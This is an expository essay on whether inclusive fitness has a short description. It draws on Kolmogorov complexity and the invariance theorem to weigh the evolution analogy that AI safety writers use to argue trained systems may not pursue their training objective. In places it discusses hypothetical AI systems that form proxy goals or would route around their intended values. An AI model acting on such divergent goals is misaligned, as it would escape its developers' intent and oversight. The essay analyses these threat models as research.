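# Is inclusive fitness a simple target? How its description length depends on the language it is written in

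## Inclusive fitness, description length and the argument that joins them

In evolutionary biology, an organism's inclusive fitness is its effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through the offspring of relatives, which count for less the more distant the relative. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced this measure of reproductive success in 1964 to explain why animals help their kin even when this harms the helper. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to argue that training an AI system on one objective does not guarantee that the system will pursue that objective itself. They point out that natural selection favoured high inclusive fitness in every generation of human ancestors, yet humans care about other things and use contraception.

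The dispute is over whether inclusive fitness is simple regardless of the language used to describe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called it a "very exact, very simple loss function" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. A loss function is the quantity that a neural network is trained to minimise. A few months later, his colleague Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, described human values in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) as "much more complex and fragile" than inclusive fitness, and so harder to pass on to a machine. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied beneath the essay that complexity is "probably relative to the learning process and inductive biases in question". Inductive biases are a learner's built-in leanings towards some solutions over others.

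If natural selection worked for millions of years on a target that is easy to state and still failed to instil it, an engineer with a complicated target should expect to do worse. The failure is weaker evidence about engineers if the target is easy to state only for someone with a degree in biology. The example can serve as a warning even without the claim that the target is simple. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, uses it without mentioning simplicity, saying that evolution "optimized" humans for leaving more offspring and that humans act on objectives of their own, such as pleasure, love and curiosity. Assessing the further claim of simplicity requires a definition of inclusive fitness and a definition of length.

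### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

The ordinary measure of fitness is the number of offspring an organism has. By that measure, a honeybee worker that feeds her mother's larvae and has no offspring of her own has a fitness of zero. Hamilton's inclusive fitness also counts an organism's effects on its neighbours' offspring. It starts with the organism's own offspring, subtracts those that exist only because neighbours helped, and adds back those lost because neighbours did harm. It then adds the organism's effects on the number of offspring its neighbours have, each multiplied by a coefficient of relatedness. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, gives an example with two animals. The first has three offspring, one of which exists only because the second helped, and the first helps the second have one extra offspring. The first animal's inclusive fitness is the two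 offspring it produced without help plus r times one, where r is the relatedness between the two animals. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the total is 2.5.

Relatedness measures how similar two organisms are relative to the rest of the breeding population, not the share of genes they have in common. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the example of chimpanzees, which share about 95 per cent of their genes with humans but are not our kin in the relevant sense. Rubin defines relatedness precisely as the probability that an organism's social partner carries a given trait if the organism carries it, minus the probability that the partner carries it if the organism does not.

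The subtraction removes the effect of how common the gene is. Suppose that each organism has one copy of every gene, inherited at random from one of two unrelated parents, and that a tenth of the population carries a gene for helping. A carrier's full sibling carries the gene with probability 0.55, because half the time both siblings inherited their copy from the same parent, and otherwise the sibling inherited its copy from the other parent, who has a one in ten chance of being a carrier. For a non-carrier's sibling the probability is 0.05, so the difference is 0.5. If nine tenths of the population carry the gene, the two probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.45, and the difference is still 0.5.

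Hamilton's rule uses this quantity to settle when helping pays. A gene for helping spreads when

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between the two. (In real data all three are statistics of a whole population.) Suppose that an animal gives up one offspring of its own so that a full sibling can raise three more. Then r = 1/2, b = 3 and c = 1, so rb is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and the gene spreads. For a first cousin, with r = 1/8, the same sacrifice yields 0.375 and the gene declines. Birch and Okasha (2015) recall a remark attributed to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Two times a half and eight times an eighth both equal one, so at those numbers he would exactly break even.

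Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, distinguishes Hamilton's rule from inclusive fitness, which biologists often confuse. The rule is a condition on the statistics of a population, while inclusive fitness, as Hamilton conceived it, is a property of one individual, the sum of the effects that this individual causes. An objection to one is therefore not necessarily an objection to the other. The most general version of the rule holds for every case of natural selection because it only restates the change in a gene's frequency in more detail. Birch compares it to the truth that a candidate wins the US presidency if and only if that candidate wins more than 269 electoral votes.

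Inclusive fitness needs stronger assumptions. Larvae can be credited to the workers who reared them only if each organism's reproductive success can be written as a sum of separate contributions, one from each helper. When two helpers achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone, theorists have no agreed definition of an individual's inclusive fitness. Birch thinks the assumptions are rarely exactly true but come close under the weak selection that Hamilton thought produced complex adaptations. Calling inclusive fitness a "very exact" criterion therefore slightly overstates what the biology supports, though this alone has little bearing on whether the criterion is simple.

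### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

A description length is the number of bits (binary digits) in a description of an object in a stated language, so the same object can have different description lengths in different languages. A string of one thousand zeros takes 1,000 bits to write out in full. The English phrase "a thousand zeros" has sixteen characters, which take 128 bits at eight bits each. In a language that has an instruction for repetition, the description consists of that instruction, the digit 0 and the number 1,000, which is ten digits long in binary.

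Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived independently in the 1960s at a standard way of fixing the language. They took it to be a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine U is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, adds the usual technical condition that a program must mark its own end, so that no free punctuation creeps into the count. The subscript U is there because another machine generally gives another number, although the gap between two given machines has a ceiling that is the same for every string (the invariance theorem).

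The definition assigns a complexity to an object, which many programs can produce. The post *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives the example of list sorting. Bubblesort and quicksort are different programs for the same function, and the function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

Few strings have short descriptions. There are 2^n strings of length n, and fewer than a quarter as many programs that are more than two bits shorter than n. Therefore, on any machine, more than three quarters of these strings cannot be compressed by more than two bits. Calling a target simple places it in a small minority, so the claim could be false.

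For inclusive fitness the conditional form of the measure matters most. The conditional description length of x given y is the number of bits needed to describe x to someone who already has y:

K_U(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }.

The unconditional K_U(x) is the case in which y is empty. Let x be 1101000110 and y be 0010111001. Each is the other with every digit inverted, so a program given y can produce x just by inverting y. This saves nothing at ten digits, because the instruction to invert is longer than the string. But if x is a record of ten million coin tosses and y is its inverse, x almost certainly needs a program of about ten million bits without y, and only that short instruction with y.

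A theorem known as the chain rule connects the two forms. Up to a constant, the complexity of a pair is the complexity of one member plus the complexity of the other given the shortest program for the first:

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x|y*) + O(1),

where y* is that shortest program and O(1) stands for a term that does not grow with the strings. Now let y be a vocabulary that includes "gene", "offspring" and "relatedness", and let x be Hamilton's rule. The second term is tiny. The first may be anything but tiny, and whether it belongs on the bill depends on whether the reader of the description already owns the vocabulary. A biologist does. It is much less obvious that a genome does, or a newborn brain.

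Bédard proves in a few lines that no general method exists for finding K. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A second program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions, say ten thousand, and about forty more to specify the number one million. It would describe, in about ten thousand bits, a string that has no description shorter than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

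Any program that somebody writes therefore gives only an upper bound on description length. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (2018) mentions a 133-character C program that generates the first 15,000 digits of pi. The digits take nearly 50,000 bits to write out, but the program takes only 1,064 at eight bits a character, so the description length of the digits in C is at most 1,064 bits. A shorter C program may exist, and on a machine that does not run C the description would also have to include an interpreter. A short description in a given language proves that the object is simple in that language. If nobody has found one, the reason may only be that the people looking were not ingenious enough.

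### What the length might be a length of

The phrase "inclusive fitness is simple" can refer to at least three objects, and a fourth often slips in beside them.

The formula, rb > c, is the most literal candidate. It is a very short string, but no shorter than any other inequality of the same form. The same four symbols could mean that the price per kilo times the weight exceeds the money a shopper has. The formula is about evolution only because of what its letters mean, and the length of the string doesn't include those meanings.

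The selection criterion is the quantity by which natural selection keeps or discards variants in the actual world. Gene frequencies shift as organisms live, breed and die, without anything calculating this quantity. A full description of the criterion would require a procedure that takes the state of the world and returns the number. The procedure would have to pick out the organisms, trace their descent, identify gene variants, and work out how many offspring a neighbour would have had without a given act of help.

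Some doubt also remains about which procedure is right. Turner, in his reply to So8res, pointed out that the history of selection fits "inclusive fitness for genomes" and "inclusive fitness for any matching pattern of information" equally well, whether nucleotides or binary digits carry the information. So8res had already granted much of this, writing that evolution is not coherent enough to count as wanting any one thing. There is a related ambiguity within biology. Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, separates two roles for a concept of fitness: it can be used to predict changes in gene frequency, or as the standard by which an organism's traits count as improved. Calling inclusive fitness evolution's "objective" relies on the second role, although the effect of natural selection on variants concerns the first.

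An inner goal is one that an organism itself represents and pursues, so inclusive fitness is a human inner goal only if something in the human brain refers to it and uses it to guide behaviour. *Thou Art Godshatter* observes that no human being had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Love of one's children is closely related to inclusive fitness, but it refers to something else. So8res asks parents whether, if their children were about to move from flesh to silicon, they would protest that the move destroyed almost everything of value. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise claim in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people care about proxies such as friendship, love, family and children, and hardly at all about genes.

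The length of an inner goal is conditional on what the organism already has, whether by inheritance or from experience, so it can differ from the length of the criterion. Someone who has just finished Rubin's book could adopt the spread of their own genes as a life's purpose in one sentence, but the procedure for computing inclusive fitness from the state of the world would be no shorter. MIRI's sentence in *AGI Ruin* moves from the simplicity of the loss function, which is the criterion, to the failure of an "explicit internal representation" to form, which concerns the inner goal. That failure is surprising on these grounds only if a short criterion makes for a short inner goal, and this needs an argument.

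The fourth object is the behaviour that maximises fitness, and its length is separate from the length of the goal. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. To choose its meals by reasoning from the goal, it would need to know every link in that chain and many others. *Thou Art Godshatter* adds that biologists have only recently come to understand some of the causes of reproductive success, such as reciprocal altruism and costly signalling, and that an agent which set out to maximise inclusive fitness without such knowledge "would fall flat on its face". Most of the length of the behaviour comes from facts about winters, fat and rivals, so it is no evidence about the length of the goal, which can still take one line to state.

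## The view that inclusive fitness is a short target

### The argument from evolution

Set out as premises, the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares is:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness strictly, and inclusive fitness is a simple criterion.
2. Humans nevertheless did not come to pursue inclusive fitness.
3. The goals that people would want an AI system to have are more complicated than inclusive fitness.
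4. Developers who train a system towards those goals should therefore expect no better result.

Neither author wrote down all four steps together. Yudkowsky's 2022 list has the first two. He writes that human ancestors were "optimized very strictly around this one thing and nothing else", and that the mismatch became apparent only late, when technology such as contraception arrived much faster than natural selection could respond. His conclusion is narrower than step 4. He rejects any plan that assumes a system trained on a simple concept will end up pursuing exactly that concept.

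The comparison with human values comes mostly from Soares's essay. Yudkowsky makes a related comparison elsewhere in his list. He denies that good values have a simple core that would be easier for gradient descent to find than a plain desire for inclusive fitness would have been for natural selection. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares restate the second premise and leave simplicity out. People compete for promotions and for places at Ivy League universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, and the banks have to pay their donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a safe treatment that prevents every illness and lengthens healthy life by replacing all the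 DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it and that almost everyone would eventually take it, although it would end the family's genetic line. They allow that a handful of people may really care about their genes. They argue that an AI that cared about kindness only as much as people care about genetic fitness would invent the equivalent of birth control for kindness.

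If inclusive fitness is simple, natural selection did not fail because its target was too complicated for a brain to hold. Someone could otherwise use that explanation to argue that a developer who picks an easy target has less to worry about.

The premises do not all need "simple" in the same sense. In the first, the word describes the selection criterion. The second makes no claim about length, but it describes a failure on an easy target only if inclusive fitness was also a short inner goal. The third compares two targets by one measure. Extending the argument to developers means comparing two learners as well, so inclusive fitness must be simple for natural selection, and human values complicated for gradient descent, by that same measure.

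If all reasonable languages gave roughly the same description lengths, the whole argument could rely on one sense of "simple". Yudkowsky's list and Soares's essay don't specify a language. Neither cites the theorem that best supports their claim, so the defence based on that theorem is a reconstruction.

### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two universal machines U and V of the usual kind, there is a number c such that

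K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

The number depends on the two machines and not on the string. Swapping the machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, usually with a different number. These numbers are called translation constants.

Bédard takes the programming languages Lisp and Python as his example. For them the proof has five steps:

1. Take any string x, and let q be the shortest Python program that prints it.
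2. Write a Python interpreter in Lisp, that is, a Lisp program that reads any Python program and carries it out. Let c be its length in bits.
3. Put the interpreter in front of q. The result is a Lisp program that prints x, and it is c bits longer than q.
4. The shortest Lisp program for x cannot be longer than this one, so the description length of x in Lisp is at most its description length in Python plus c.
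5. The interpreter contains nothing about x, so the same c serves for every string.

The general proof replaces the interpreter with a number. All machines are numbered in one list, and the universal machine U imitates any of them when a program begins with that machine's number. The added length depends on how the number is written. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, write the number e as e zeros followed by a one, so a machine in position one million adds 1,000,001 bits. Bédard writes it in binary after a marker of its length, which takes about forty bits. Both proofs are sound because the theorem requires only that the constant be fixed, however large it is.

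A defender of the argument can use the theorem to argue that a large enough difference in description length between inclusive fitness and human values is a fact about the targets, whatever language they are described in, because switching from one language to another changes each target's length by no more than a constant.

The theorem does not cover every language, even among the universal ones. Bédard mentions a machine that accepts a program only as a row of ones, where the number of ones stands for the program. A ten-bit program then needs more than a thousand ones, and each further bit doubles the row, so no constant bounds the difference in length. The theorem also does not cover languages that are not universal. An ordinary universal machine can imitate such a language with an interpreter of fixed length, but nobody can write an interpreter for Lisp in that language.

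### A machine built for one target

Let t be any string, for example a million-bit description of human values. Suppose a machine V reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, V prints t and stops, so the complexity of t on V is one bit. If the bit is 0, V runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine U would. Every program for U therefore works on V with a 0 added to the front, so V can compute everything U can.

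The invariance theorem still holds for U and V. Imitating V on U requires an interpreter that contains t, so the translation constant in that direction is at least the complexity of t on U, minus one. The million bits have moved from the description into the constant. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe the long program as "buried" inside the machine. They add that for any two strings, someone can construct a universal machine that reverses the order of their complexities. On V, human values take one bit and inclusive fitness takes one bit more than it did on U.

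Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept the result and call it a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in specially designed examples. They compare it to a programming language with a long, complicated string stored under the name j. The instruction "print j" is short, but the full string reappears when the program is compiled into machine code. Only a few strings can have short descriptions on any machine, so a machine can be tailored to favour a few targets but never most of them.

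These are fair replies to a critic who builds a machine merely to win the argument, but they have less force against machines that came about for other reasons. A person can specify human values quite briefly as "what I would want if I thought about it for long enough", because their brain supplies the rest. The brain resembles V with human values built in in this respect, and nobody designed it as a counterexample.

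### The search for a natural machine

If theorists could identify one machine as the natural one, they could measure all description lengths on it and ignore tailored machines. Rathmanner and Hutter propose that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. V fails this test because its interpreter contains t. But there is no agreed reference machine, and the obvious choice, the most natural machine, makes the definition circular, as they admit. They show that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, and they think people may find it easier to agree on a natural encoding. Otherwise, they assume that any two intuitively natural machines have short interpreters for each other, so the choice between them hardly matters.

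In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to measure how natural a computer is without any agreed starting point. His idea was that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so he studied a random process in which universal computers emulate one another. If each computer turned up with a fixed probability in the long run, those probabilities would measure how natural each one is. Müller proved that the process has no such stable distribution on the set of all computers. He thinks the reason it fails suggests that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too, although restricting the process to a smaller class of computers may remove some of the dependence on the choice of computer.

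There is some experimental evidence that simple machines agree on which strings are complex, even when nobody has picked the machines for their agreement. Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write on a tape) with two states and two symbols, and all 256 of the simplest cellular automata (rows of cells that each change according to their neighbours). They then counted how often each short string appeared. Strings that random programs produce often tend to have short programs, so the counts give a ranking by complexity. Among three-digit strings, the Turing machines produced 000 and 111 about 44 per cent of the time each, 010 and 101 about 5 per cent each, and the other four 1.4 per cent or less. The cellular automata gave the same order once Delahaye and Zenil pooled strings that are mirror images or inversions of one another. This gives the defender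 some support, but the strings had only three digits, and nobody has run a comparable test on anything like a goal.

Another approach is to choose a language that suits a particular learner. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT2C2*, note that the first forty binary digits of pi after the point have a short description in any language that can compute pi, but that people see no pattern in them. They built a deliberately weak language from operations people can carry out in their heads, such as printing and repeating. In this language, sequences that volunteers produced while trying to be random were simpler than sequences from a computer's random number generator. The language suits its purpose because it is not universal, but for the same reason the guarantee in both directions no longer holds. For the argument from evolution, this approach would need one language for natural selection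 and another for gradient descent, with no theorem to connect them.

### When a ranking survives translation

Without a natural machine, the defender has to show that inclusive fitness comes out shorter than human values on all the machines that matter. The invariance theorem gives an exact condition. Let a be the target that is shorter on U, and b the longer one. Let c₁ be the length of an interpreter for U written for V, and c₂ the length of an interpreter for V written for U. Then

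K_V(a) ≤ K_U(a) + c₁, and

K_V(b) ≥ K_U(b) − c₂.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

K_V(b) − K_V(a) ≥ [K_U(b) − K_U(a)] − (c₁ + c₂).

The order is certain to stay the same only if the gap on U exceeds the sum of the two constants. The larger constant alone is not enough, because translation may lengthen the short target's description by up to one constant while shortening the long target's by up to the other.

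Suppose a takes 500 bits on U and b takes 5,500, a gap of 5,000. If each constant is 1,000 bits, the short target takes at most 1,500 bits on V and the long one at least 4,500, so the order holds. If each constant is 3,000 bits, the short target may take up to 3,500 bits on V and the long one as few as 2,500, so the order may still hold, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, stress that the theorem's constants can be arbitrarily large and that they affect short strings most. Kolmogorov was more hopeful about practical cases. In a 1965 passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, he doubted that anyone could pick a particular machine without "explicit arbitrariness", but he supposed that the estimates from different reasonable machines would "converge on hundreds of bits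 instead of tens of thousands". He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, well defined. The novel has more than half a million words, so a difference of a few hundred bits is negligible.

Chaitin later measured some constants on a real machine, a universal machine that he defines in a version of Lisp in *The Limits of Mathematics*. One of his small programs for it reads a string in which every digit appears twice and stops when it meets two digits that differ, so that 0011001101 yields 0101. The program has twenty characters of seven bits each, so any string of n bits has a description of at most 2n + 140 bits on this machine. Joining the programs for two strings into a program for the pair adds 56 bits. In another version of the book, the same routines have longer Lisp encodings, and the constants are 469 bits instead of 140 and 140 bits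 instead of 56. These are the lengths of small routines on one machine, not of interpreters between two, but they are in the range that Kolmogorov guessed, and a change in the encoding alone multiplied them by about three.

The universal machine can be defined in one short line of Chaitin's Lisp because the language has built-in instructions for reading a program and running it. John Tromp designed the binary lambda calculus, which has far less built in, for concrete work of this kind. According to *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT*, he was responding to Chaitin's complaint that the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function, is elegant but too slow to use. Tromp replied that only certain habits make it slow, such as counting in ones, and that arithmetic can be done in binary instead. He also replaced each variable's name with a number that tells how many functions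 to count outwards to find the one it belongs to. Every program in this notation is a string of bits, including a self-interpreter, which is a program that runs any other program in the same language, so anyone who writes one can find its length by counting the bits.

Hamilton's rule, rb > c, has four symbols and takes 32 bits at eight bits each. Even on Kolmogorov's estimate, the constant is a few hundred bits, which is enough to reverse the order of two formulas that size. The defender doesn't need to compare formulas, however, because the claim is about inclusive fitness and human values. If a full description of human values takes a million bits in Lisp and a full description of inclusive fitness takes ten thousand, the gap of 990,000 bits is too large to be reversed by any pair of interpreters that Kolmogorov would have thought reasonable.

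### What the constant contains

Kolmogorov's estimate applies to machines like Lisp and Python, and neither has a word for offspring. Inclusive fitness takes one line in the English of evolutionary biologists. An interpreter for that language would have to contain everything a reader without the concepts "offspring" and "gene copy" would need to understand them. It would have to specify whether a strawberry plant that grows from a runner is an offspring of the first plant or a further part of it, and whether two identical stretches of DNA are copies of one gene if they arose by separate mutations. For Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined treatment, it would have to specify whether a child with no DNA still carries its parents' genes. The translation constant between Lisp and this English is roughly the length of a description of the relevant biology.

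One could also keep the same machine and give the reader the biology as side information. The invariance theorem holds for conditional description lengths too, but only when the reader has the same side information on both machines. It puts no limit on the difference between a reader who knows biology and one who does not. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest a similar remedy for predicting how a short string will continue. They put all relevant prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the string, which makes the whole so long that the choice of machine hardly matters. Given all of science, inclusive fitness certainly has a short description. But that length now depends on what the reader knows instead of on the machine, and natural selection had no access to that knowledge.

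A defender of this view does better to measure both targets on a bare machine and count the bits needed to define the vocabulary. Both descriptions must define bodies, people, parents and children, which takes, say, s bits. Inclusive fitness takes a further g bits for gene variants, relatedness and the rest of the procedure that computes it. Human values take a further h bits for everything else that people care about, such as the art and fine food that Soares mentions. If these parts have little in common, the lengths are about s + g and s + h, so s cancels and inclusive fitness is the shorter target whenever g is smaller than h. It stays shorter on any other machine if the interpreters between the two machines are short compared with h − g.

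Put this way, the claim is plausible, and it does not depend on anyone knowing biology. (A later section counts some of the bits in g.) Its weak point is the assumption that h is large. A list of human values looks long, but Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest description, however long the program takes to run. A program that finds the humans in a model of the world, simulates them thinking at great length and reports what they settle on may be fairly short. That program would describe human values if the phrase means people's considered conclusions. No general method finds the shortest description, so nobody can simply check that h is large.

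Yudkowsky's list includes an indirect target of this kind, an AI that pursues what people would want if their wishes were extrapolated in an idealised way. He thinks developers could not achieve it on a first attempt because what they would have to teach is "too weird and complicated". His objection concerns what developers can teach a neural network with current methods. A target with a short description on a bare machine can still be hard to teach, and a defender who relies on Kolmogorov complexity has to allow that this may also be true of inclusive fitness.

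The third premise also needs more than an order on bare machines. It applies a conclusion about natural selection to gradient descent, so the order has to hold in whatever languages those two processes work in. The constant between those languages includes everything built into one but not the other. The training data of a neural network trained on a large collection of text contains the words "offspring" and "gene" many thousands of times, and a great deal of writing about what people value. Both targets may be short for such a network, and which is shorter depends on the text it was trained on.

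## The view that inclusive fitness is long in the terms a genome can use

Critics of the claim that inclusive fitness is simple point out that parents pass on a genome without any text explaining what a gene is. They therefore measure description length in the language that natural selection had to work with, in which a description can use only what a genome can build into a body and what that body can then learn from its surroundings. They argue that inclusive fitness has a very long description in this language, while food and pain have short ones.

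### The DNA funnel

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and several co-authors made the argument in 2019, as part of a theory of when a selection process produces something that pursues its own goals. Natural selection keeps or discards variants of DNA, which produces the brain's detailed structure only indirectly, so selection does not set the strength of each connection between neurons. Hubinger and his co-authors call this an information funnel, because anything innate in the brain has to come through the DNA, and they think it favours brains with compressed descriptions. They see no such funnel in ordinary neural network training, where gradient descent sets each weight directly.

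An innate goal takes up little of the genome if the senses supply most of what it refers to. Pain starts with signals from the skin and organs, and food comes with a taste and a smell, so the genome only has to connect these inputs to the rest of the brain. But early humans could not sense DNA, and nothing they saw or heard allowed them to infer that it existed or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To pursue inclusive fitness, they would have needed a model of DNA and of the factors that influence fitness, and the genome would have had to specify all of it.

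Conditional description length expresses the same argument. Let E be everything that a person's senses take in, and let x be a goal. The genome has to supply about K(x|E) bits, and experience saves

K(x) − K(x|E).

A genome can describe food much more briefly by referring to senses the body already has, such as taste. If Hubinger and his co-authors are right, this barely shortens the description of inclusive fitness. Food could therefore have the shorter description for a genome even if it had the longer one on a bare machine, where the description would have to include a good deal of chemistry and digestion.

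The formula also reveals a weakness in the argument, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Gregor Mendel worked out that heredity comes in discrete units by crossing pea plants and counting the results, which any patient farmer could have done. A program with unlimited time might extract the principles of inheritance from one lifetime's ordinary observations, which would make K(x|E) much smaller than the argument assumes. It is safer to count the bits needed by a learner who has E and only a human brain's time to think about it. By that measure, experience saved early humans very few bits, since none of them arrived at the concept.

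Hubinger and his co-authors also give a more general reason to expect proxies. Many goals correlate with a selection criterion in the situations organisms actually meet, but very few match it everywhere. The simplest goal that correlates with it in those situations is therefore likely to be simpler than any that matches it everywhere. This reasoning applies to short criteria as well as long ones, but it fails if the criterion is simpler than all its proxies.

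### Running time as a separate cost

Suppose a child had an innate concept of inclusive fitness and cared about nothing else. To learn not to stub its toe, it would have to realise that an injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. It would need similar reasoning to learn to eat, cooperate and stay warm. Hubinger and his co-authors doubt that early humans had the computing power for this. They regard proxies as answers worked out in advance by natural selection. Pain tends to go with lower fitness, so the child can simply avoid pain.

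This argument is about computation at the moment of decision, so the length of the goal doesn't affect it. A one-line goal can take very long to apply, and a long list of proxies can be quick to use. An innate concept of a gene would solve the length problem, but the child would be just as slow to decide. A much faster brain would make the decisions easier, but it would help with the length only if the senses supplied enough evidence to work out what genes are.

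Pressure for short descriptions and pressure for speed also have different effects in the theory. Writing down every turn of one long maze takes more space than writing a general method for finding a path, so a process that favours short descriptions may produce a system that searches for its own solutions. A process that favours speed makes such systems less likely, but those that do arise are more likely to have proxy goals, because proxies save time. A genome under both pressures could end up building brains that search and pursue proxy goals, roughly as human brains do.

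### Fitness as a reward

A genome would not need an innate model of genes if a brain could learn to pursue fitness by being rewarded for it. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has worked with Turner on a theory of human values, argues that fitness would make a very poor reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, which works best when rewards are frequent and follow soon after the behaviour. An organism cannot measure its inclusive fitness during its lifetime, and could at most estimate it from the descendants it can see, who are few and appear long after the actions that helped produce them.

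Suppose that a woman shares a harvest with her sister, and that a niece survives five years later because of it. By then the woman has done thousands of other things, so a reward at that moment could not single out the shared harvest. Inclusive fitness also counts only the offspring that the sister would not otherwise have had, and no sense organ can detect which offspring those are.

When rewards are rare and late, engineers often add rewards for earlier steps, a method known as reward shaping. Pope thinks natural selection arrived at the same solution, so that the brain rewards sex, for example, instead of offspring. He suspects that nothing in the human reward system rewards inclusive fitness itself.

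He compares the result to an experiment in which researchers train many models with a reward function F, score the finished models on a criterion C, and adjust F until the resulting models score well. In human evolution, C is inclusive fitness and F is whatever the brain's reward system responds to. If the researchers then use the same F to train new models in a different environment, those models may earn plenty of reward but do badly on C. Researchers can make F resemble C more closely by running a self-replicating program many times in different environments, estimating its fitness from the results and rewarding it accordingly. But an organism lives only once, and its genome can reward it only for things that happen while it is alive.

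Pope's argument holds even if inclusive fitness has a short description. "The number of my grandchildren" is fairly brief for someone who can see them, but it would be useless as a signal for teaching a teenager what to eat. Pope explains why a brain needs more immediate rewards, but he does not rule out that a brain with such rewards could also have an innate drive aimed at fitness, if there were some way to install one.

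### Learned concepts have no fixed address

People who study biology learn the concept of inclusive fitness. In principle, the genome could let the brain learn the concept and specify only that the brain should pursue whatever the concept refers to. Turner argued in 2022 that this is nearly impossible for learned concepts in general.

He gives the example of a developer who wants an AI system to value trees. With enough training, the system will probably form a concept of a tree. But before training, nobody can tell which parts of the network will encode the concept or in what form, so nobody can write code that reads off how many trees the system believes there are. Turner thinks a genome faces the same obstacle, because a person's knowledge of the world is probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which probably starts with random connections. Where each concept forms then depends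 on learning. Even the location of the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.

Sensory signals, by contrast, arrive at places that development fixes in advance, so they are the sensory primitives of the genome's language. A genome could specify a circuit that takes the output of certain cells in the retina, responds to the rough shape of a cute face and triggers a reward. Turner concludes that a genome can specify circuits of this kind, but not one that fires when a person is thinking about death, family, seeking power or cheating on a partner. If he is right about family, a genome certainly can't specify a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about inclusive fitness.

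Turner uses the example of people blind from birth to argue against the idea that concepts end up in roughly the same relative positions in every brain because everyone learns edges before shapes and shapes before people. People blind from birth develop dramatically different functional areas. A circuit that relied on the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about other people. A commenter objected that a difference in anatomy need not be a difference in how the brain processes a concept. Turner's example is good evidence against a fixed position in the skull, but weaker evidence against subtler kinds of address, such as a characteristic pattern of connections that forms around an idea.

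Turner presents the result as a trilemma, in which at least one of three things must be true:

- Genomes have overcome the obstacle, and AI developers can overcome it too.
- Genomes have overcome it in some way that AI developers cannot copy.
- Genomes cannot directly refer to the great majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

He accepts the last of these. He first estimated a chance of less than 4 per cent that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After talking with the researcher Richard Ngo, he estimated a chance of about 8 per cent that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3 per cent, partly because of an old dispute over whether chicks' pecking is innate. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought it was, but his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements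 the chick makes inside the egg. These percentages are his personal judgement and are not based on a calculation.

Another commenter objected to the word "directly", because whether a genome specifies a feature of the brain depends on the encoding, and anyone free to choose the encoding can put all the information in it. This is the same problem as the tailored machine in the invariance theorem, with the genome as the program. The commenter suggested treating the brain as a function of two inputs, genome and environment, and asking how much information each carries about a feature. Turner's distinction can still be made in those terms. He grants that genomes reliably lead to brains with edge detectors in the visual cortex, but he thinks the brain learns them from what the eyes see, much as image-recognition networks do.

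### Picking out a concept by examples

A critic in the same discussion proposed a way for genomes to do without addresses. Suppose that a genome encoded ten compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, an innate routine could present the pictures, find the neuron that responded most strongly, and attach a drive to it. The critic meant this only to show that a few constraints can pick out a concept without defining it, and did not believe that genomes store pictures. For instance, a genome could pick out the concept of death as the one that fits something that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act.

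This could take few bits. If a brain had a million concepts in a fixed order, twenty bits would be enough to single one out, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. But learned concepts come in no fixed order, so the genome has to encode a test that only the right concept passes. The test will probably be longer than twenty bits, but it may still be far shorter than a definition of a tree.

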